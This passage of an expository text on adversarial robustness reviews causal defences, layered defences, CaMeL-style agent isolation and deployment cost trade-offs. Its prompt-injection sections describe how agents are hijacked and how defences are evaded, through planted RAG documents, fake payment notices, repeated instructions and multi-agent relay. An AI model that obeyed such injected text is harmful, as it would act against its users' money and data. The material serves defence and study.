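*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs data from several environments, such as photographs from different hospitals. It looks for a way of representing the inputs such that one and the same classifier is the best choice in every environment:

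minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

Here Φ turns an input into features, w classifies them and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The method does not require a complete causal graph, but it assumes that the relation between the label and its causes is the same in every environment, and that the environments differ enough to expose the unstable relations.

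Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on coloured handwritten digits that the classifier had to sort into low and high. They made 25% of the labels wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate on the training data and 17.1% accurate on the test data, while one trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. The test reversed a single known correlation, and no attacker searched for the model's weaknesses.

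In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, in a linear setting, IRM can prefer a classifier that uses unstable features unless there are more environments than dimensions of such features. The coloured digits had two environments and one unstable feature, but a photograph could have thousands. For non-linear models, they proved that a model can come very close to satisfying IRM's practical training criterion and still behave much like an ordinary one when the test data differ enough from the training data, and an attacker can create such data.

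### Modelling how a label produces an input

Most classifiers predict the label directly from the image. A *generative classifier* instead learns how each class produces images, written p(x | y), and picks the class with the highest p(x | y) · p(y). The causal assumption is that the label causes the image and that this process stays the same when other things change.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built such a classifier for handwritten digits, with a separate generative model for each digit. At test time, it searches for the version of each digit that best reproduces the input. They tested it against many attacks, including one designed around its structure, and found it unusually robust under several measures of distance.

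The success did not carry over to harder images. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained robust models for handwritten digits but found that robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial examples. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated or substantially weakened thirteen defences, including another generative classifier.

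The causal assumption is also weakest under attack, when the defence most relies on it. An attacker alters the image after the natural process has produced it, so p(x | y) no longer describes what the classifier receives.

### CausalAdv and the separation of content from style

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) includes the attacker in its causal graph. Content causes both the image and the label, while style affects only the image and is independent of content. The perturbation depends on the image, the label and the classifier's parameters, and an attack is an intervention on the perturbation.

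Content and style are independent in general, but they become related once the image is known. If a picture is dark, either the object is dark or the lighting is dim, so learning that the lighting was bright makes a dark object more likely. A classifier can therefore use style to predict the label. Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that attackers exploit this relation, and they train the model to make the relation similar for clean and attacked images.

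Real images do not come with separate measurements of content and style, so the method estimates both from the network's features. It assumes that style is normally distributed and estimates it from feature directions that the label classifier does not use. The training loss is the usual loss on attacked images plus terms for predicting the label from the estimated style. Without these terms, one version of the method is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and another is TRADES.

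Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 49.58% to 51.56% for the first version and from 52.46% to 54.09% for the second. In a smaller network, the first version also lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 80.4%, so part of its gain may come from the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The second version barely lowered clean accuracy in that network.

The researchers also ran an adaptive attack that added the method's own training loss to the attacker's objective, and accuracy fell only from 51.82% to 51.68%. But lengthening the ordinary PGD attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy to 48.05%, which suggests that 20 steps were too few for a convincing adaptive test. The method's improvement looks real but small. It does not confirm the causal explanation, because extra loss terms can also help by reducing overfitting, and this method did reduce robust overfitting.

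### Removing filters to detect an attack

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) applies causal reasoning to the classifier instead of the world. Each filter in the classifier's last convolutional layer responds to a particular visual pattern. The detector removes these filters one at a time and measures how much the predicted class's probability falls. If removing a filter lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, that filter's score is 0.05. A filter with a positive score counts as causal.

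The detector then compares the scores with those of each class's prototype, the image in that class that the network classifies most confidently. On ImageNet, it flags an input if the predicted class is not among the five classes whose prototypes have the most similar scores. The detector needs no assumptions about how images arise, because the causal graph is the network itself, but it does assume that the network uses much the same filters for genuine members of a class as for the prototype.

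In tests on 6,000 ImageNet images, the detector flagged between 66% and 100% of attacked images, depending on the attack, and 29.82% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it flagged between 70% and 88% of attacked images and 10.14% of clean ones. These detection rates include attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer, so they do not measure how many successful attacks the detector would stop.

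The perfect detection score was against the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. This attack left every filter with a score of zero, possibly because it made the network so confident that removing a single filter no longer mattered. If so, an attacker could avoid detection by stopping the attack earlier.

Debbi used standard attacks that did not target the detector. An obvious adaptive attack would be feature matching, which Tramèr and colleagues used against similar detectors. It should make the filter scores look normal as well. A filter can be a real cause of the network's answer and still respond to a pattern the attacker added.

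### Removing passages to find a prompt injection

Language-model agents are a better setting for this kind of experiment, because their input comes in pieces that a program can remove. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, check for prompt injection whenever an agent proposes a risky action, such as sending money:

1. Calculate how likely the agent is to propose that action with the full context.
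2. Repeat the calculation without the user's request, and then without each outside passage in turn.
3. Flag any passage whose removal lowers the probability more than removing the user's request does.
4. Have another language model delete instructions from the flagged passages.
5. Blank out the reasoning that the agent has written since the first flagged passage, and let it choose again.

The influence of a piece of context X on an action Y is log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X), divided by the length of the action in tokens. Suppose the probability of a payment is 0.8 with the full context, 0.7 without the user's request and 0.02 without a certain email. Before the division, the request's influence is 0.13 and the email's is 3.7, so the system flags the email. The system calculates these probabilities on a smaller model, because commercial models often do not provide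 them.

Step 5 deals with instructions that the agent has already accepted. In one example, a letter from a landlord contained a false notice that the agent had to pay before it could read the full document. Cleaning the letter was not enough, because the agent had already recorded the payment as necessary in its notes. Without step 5, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack from 32.5% to 0.6%. PromptArmor, which cleans every passage, did equally well against the attack. On harmless tasks, however, the agent took 2.4 times as long with PromptArmor as with no defence, compared with 1.3 times as long with CausalArmor. It also succeeded at more of those tasks with CausalArmor, at 56% against 41%. Most of CausalArmor's advantage over PromptArmor therefore comes from cleaning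 passages selectively.

The harder test was DoomArena, where a language model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product database to mislead the agent. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.87% of the time without a defence and 3.65% of the time with CausalArmor. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. This attacker adapted to the conversation but did not design its text to defeat the influence test.

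Kim and colleagues say their method is not a full causal model. It assumes that the system can separate trusted from untrusted text, that removing one piece at a time reveals that piece's influence, and that the smaller model responds much as the agent does. They concede that an attacker could in theory spread influence so thinly over many passages that none crosses the threshold. They think such attacks are hard to write, because one passage usually has to trigger the action.

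An attacker might defeat the test more easily by repeating an instruction. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may appear to have little influence. The system might still flag them, because the user's request also has little influence on a hijacked action, but the margin would be much smaller. The attacker would need to control more than one passage. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of passages, which would help but require many more calculations.

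They also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task:

(number of steps) × (number of harmful actions) × e^−(β + γ)

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without the suspect text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text still favours that action. With 20 steps and 10 harmful actions, a combined margin of 5 gives a limit of 1.35, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a margin of 10 gives about 0.9%. The proof assumes that γ is positive, meaning that cleaning has worked, so it cannot show that the defence will withstand an attacker who gets text past the influence test or the cleaning model.

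### When causal knowledge is necessary

A defender who wants to change what people do can hardly do without causal knowledge. *Strategic classification* studies people who alter their behaviour because they know how a system will evaluate them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish *gaming*, which changes the measured features but not the quality the system is meant to assess, from *improvement*, which changes both.

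Suppose an app store announces that it will favour files without the piece of code in the earlier example. If the code does the damage, developers who remove it make their files safer. If it is only a leftover, removing it makes harmful files harder to detect without making them safer. The store's records look the same in both cases, so the store cannot use them to judge whether the policy is wise.

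Miller and colleagues proved that any procedure for designing incentives that encourage improvement must also solve a non-trivial problem of causal inference. Their proof is a stronger argument for causal methods than the experiments on image classifiers, but it concerns a different goal, because a defender who only wants to recognise a slightly altered photograph does not need to improve the attacker's behaviour.

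### Have causal methods earned their claimed advantage?

Causal methods have not yet done better against attackers. CausalAdv gained about two percentage points from its causal terms, much less than adversarial training has gained from more and better synthetic images. The main evidence for IRM comes from a fixed change in the data rather than an adaptive attacker, and the promising early results of generative classifiers have not carried over to harder images. CausAdv raises too many false alarms for most uses, even before anyone attacks it directly.

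CausalArmor is the most promising of these methods, because it performs a real intervention on the agent's input and saves much time. MELON also uses a counterfactual test, running the agent again without the user's request. It stopped every pre-written attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed against the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues. That is a discouraging precedent, but CausalArmor measures influence more finely and might do better. A fair test would give the attacker the influence scores, control of several passages and enough attempts to learn from them.

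## Combining defences and deciding whether they are enough

Operators can use several defences at once. For example, a filter may screen a document before an adversarially trained model reads it, and another program may check any action that results. Extra layers help less the more often they fail on the same attacks as the other layers.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose three filters each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third filters add nothing. In general,

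P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

Testing each filter separately doesn't reveal the last two factors, and even a small overlap in what the filters miss changes the result. Suppose each filter still misses 10% of attacks, but 1% of attacks defeat every filter and the remaining misses are independent. About 1.1% of attacks then get through, roughly eleven times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent. An adaptive attacker who works out what that 1% have in common can make every attack one of that kind.

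False alarms accumulate too. If each of three filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs and any flag blocks the input, the system blocks between 1% and 3% of harmless inputs.

### An ensemble of weak detectors

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining weak defences makes a strong one. They combined three detectors for attacked CIFAR-10 images: a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, a similar network applied to the classifier's inner layers, and a kernel density score. The system flagged an image if any of the three did. The attacker treated them as a single detector whose score was the highest of the three. Fooling the unprotected classifier took a change with an average ℓ2 length of 0.11, while fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which was still imperceptible.

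The detectors' failures overlapped, but mostly in one direction. Images made to evade only the first network also evaded the density score 96% of the time, and those made to evade only the second did so 92% of the time. Images made to evade only the density score also evaded the first network 21% of the time and the second 18% of the time.

They also attacked feature squeezing, which combines colour-depth reduction with smoothing. On handwritten digits, evading the combination required a change 23% larger than evading colour-depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it required a smaller change, 0.601 against 0.945. An image that evades the combination should nearly always evade the colour-depth step too, so the attack on that step alone could probably have been stronger.

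Attackers could already beat each of these defences separately, so the experiments show only that combining weak defences is a poor substitute for a strong one. They don't show that strong defences combine badly.

### Three layers around a document search

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up documents related to a question and a language model bases its answer on them. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can try to plant a false answer. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, put three layers around such a system:

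1. A guard scores each document for repetitive wording, signs of a planted text and distance from the rest of the collection. It blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.
2. A second program scores the retrieved documents by their source, their overlap with one another and their relevance to the question, and drops those with low scores.
3. Three models from different companies answer from what remains. If no two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and repeats the vote once.

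The attacker planted five documents for each of 100 questions. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Question set | Attacker | No defence | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Unaware of the defence | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Aware of it | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Unaware of the defence | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Aware of it | 86% | 85% |

The aware attacker evaded the guard without optimisation. The original planted documents began with the exact wording of the question, which gave them a score of 0.5, just enough for the guard to block them. The aware attacker replaced the question with an ordinary title, and all 500 documents passed. This change probably also made the documents harder to retrieve, which would explain the lower success rate when no defence was used.

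The other two layers failed together because they relied on the same retrieved documents. Planted documents that support one false claim usually share more vocabulary than independently written passages do. On Natural Questions, the overlap score began to favour the planted documents once they made up about 21% of those retrieved. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted document among five, and 99% of the time when all five were planted. The three models agreed most strongly when all five were planted because, despite their different training, they were all given the same false evidence.

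The test also favoured the defence, because the second layer received a label marking the planted documents as untrusted, which a real operator would not have.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the layers made matters worse on Natural Questions. A gap of six points on 100 questions is weak evidence for that, especially because HotpotQA showed a one-point difference the other way. It is much clearer that the layers gave no useful protection. They also required up to six model calls per question instead of one, and the third layer discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 questions when there was no attack.

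Layers are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence. Mohanty and colleagues cite RobustRAG, an earlier design that generates an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it, much as a poisoned example can change only one vote in Levine and Feizi's partitioning scheme.

Adding a layer can still help a lot. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 tries in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The company's older safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

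### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. An attacker who instead sends one message to each of 10,000 people can expect about 100 successes.

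Real attempts are not independent. If the average attack success rate is 1% because the defence always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes in each scenario. The table compares published results with rates calculated as if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's documentation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures that Anthropic published for the last two models.

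| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

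Only the last two rows are directly comparable. On that benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from a company other than Anthropic. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, so an independent replication would be useful. Opus 5, released in July 2026, is clearly better than its predecessor, but an automated attacker can make many more than 15 attempts.

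An agent's resistance to attack depends as much on its tools as on its model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without safeguards, but on the computer-use test attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an agent meets, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

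An operator can limit attempts by suspending accounts or blocking senders after several alerts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of five attempts keeps the attacker's overall chance below 5%. The limit works less well if the attacker can practise on another account.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The operator can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit the harm they do. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An assistant that summarises email, for example, doesn't need permission to send or delete it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends least privilege, along with previews, confirmation and a way to undo sensitive actions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include least privilege and human oversight among ten principles for managing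 the risks of agents, and note that the evidence for them varies considerably.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the user can recognise a bad one. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, give the example of an agent that asks to buy a product identified by a code. The request looks ordinary, but the code came from an advertisement in an email rather than from the user's order history.

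CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates control from data in the software around the model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a program that calls them. It never sees the emails or web pages that the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results as variables.
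3. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text, for example by summarising it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check where the data came from and whether the operator's rules allow that use.

Suppose a user asks a system to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the notes cannot make the program send a second email, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the notes. The instruction can still make the summary false. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could also change the recipient, unless a rule in step 4 forbids it.

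Planning without seeing the data makes the agent less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that uses several cooperating agents. Standard attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. That test used an adapted version of CaMeL, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the original.

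The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. A hidden instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data, but the coordinator included it in its request to the third agent. That agent trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. After the change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but average task success fell by another 3.2 points.

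Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to prepare for screens it cannot see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with many branches, averaging 213 lines compared with 52 on AgentDojo. They report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 28% on a single attempt. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and steer the agent down a branch that the program already contained.

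Summers and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost usefulness by letting the agent plan as it goes. Their system records where each piece of data came from, blocks actions that break a rule, and tells the agent which rule it broke and which sources it may use. On AgentDyn, a harder extension of AgentDojo, an agent built on Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. With CaMeL and some other defences, few attacks succeeded but agents also completed few tasks. Giving the agent a specific explanation raised task success by 6.5 points compared with no defence, whereas a generic warning lowered it by 10.5 points and stopping at the first violation lowered it by 36.2.

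The result is promising but depends on good rules. A language model wrote them for each task from the user's request and a few examples that the researchers had corrected. Some rules also use a language model to recognise hidden instructions, so an attacker might fool that model too. The test used one standard attack that did not adapt to the rules.

### How much effort real attackers make

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that research on adversarial examples had given too little attention to how attackers behave in practice. Their evidence includes the altered phishing pages described earlier. On this view, operators should deal with simple tricks first, and a defence that fails only against a white-box attack may still be worth having.

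The advice is sensible, but operators still need to do adaptive testing. The attacker who defeated TriShieldRAG computed no gradients and only left out a sentence. Computing gradients is also less of an obstacle now. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated and always needed careful tuning to the defence. Language-model agents have since begun to do some of that tuning, and search programs can revise a prompt injection hundreds of times without access to the model's parameters.

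If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker can expect to pay about c/p for each success. At one cent per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $1. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises the cost per success to $10. This may deter a spammer who expects to earn $5 from each victim, but not someone trying to steal a company's trade secrets. If automation makes attempts ten times cheaper, the cost per success falls back to $1.

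### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison the training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality.

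The article does not prescribe adversarial training or any other method, and it sets no minimum robust accuracy. The measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider could therefore have trouble justifying a defence that it had tested only on old attacks, but the article does not specify how strong the test must be. An ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside this duty.

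As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers planning in late 2026 need to check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

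### A worked deployment decision

Suppose a company runs an email assistant that handles a million tasks a month. A completed task is worth $0.50 and costs $0.02 in computing. About 100 tasks a month contain an attack, and a successful one costs $5,000 on average. The company considers four designs:

- *Model alone.* Standard attacks succeed 20% of the time, and adaptive ones always do.
- *Model with a detector.* Standard attacks succeed 4% of the time and adaptive ones 90%, similar to what Nasr and colleagues measured for several detectors. The detector wrongly blocks 0.5% of tasks and adds 10% to computing.
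- *Detector and limited permissions.* The assistant writes freely only to the user's existing contacts. This cuts the damage from a successful attack to $500, but 2% of tasks need a confirmation that takes $0.10 of the user's time.
- *A design like CaMeL.* It completes 13.4 points fewer tasks, uses 1.88 times the computing and lets 0.2% of attacks through. These figures come from the separate tests described above, so they are only a rough guide.

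The table gives monthly costs in dollars. Where there are two figures, the first is for standard attacks and the second for adaptive ones.

| Design | Tasks no longer completed | False alarms and confirmations | Extra computing | Attack damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 / 500,000 | 100,000 / 500,000 |
| With a detector | 0 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 20,000 / 450,000 | 24,500 / 454,500 |
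| Detector and limited permissions | 0 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 / 45,000 | 8,500 / 51,500 |
| Like CaMeL | 67,000 | 0 | 17,600 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 85,600 / 85,600 |

For an image classifier, the first column would hold the cost of lost clean accuracy.

The detector looks well worth adding against standard attacks, but it prevents little of the damage from adaptive ones. Limited permissions help in both cases because they reduce the damage even when an attack goes undetected. On these assumptions, the third design is the best choice.

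The answer changes if successful attacks do more harm. Suppose limited permissions still cut the damage to a tenth. Against standard attacks, the CaMeL-like design is cheaper only if an unrestricted attack would cost more than about $390,000. Against adaptive attackers, the break-even point is about $8,900. A company that tested its detector only on standard attacks could therefore choose the wrong design for any loss between these two figures. The figure for the CaMeL-like design is optimistic because it leaves out attacks that corrupt the content of a message without adding an action.

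Averages also hide rare, very large losses. If one forwarded file could bankrupt the company, the assistant should not have access to that file, even if the expected cost is low.
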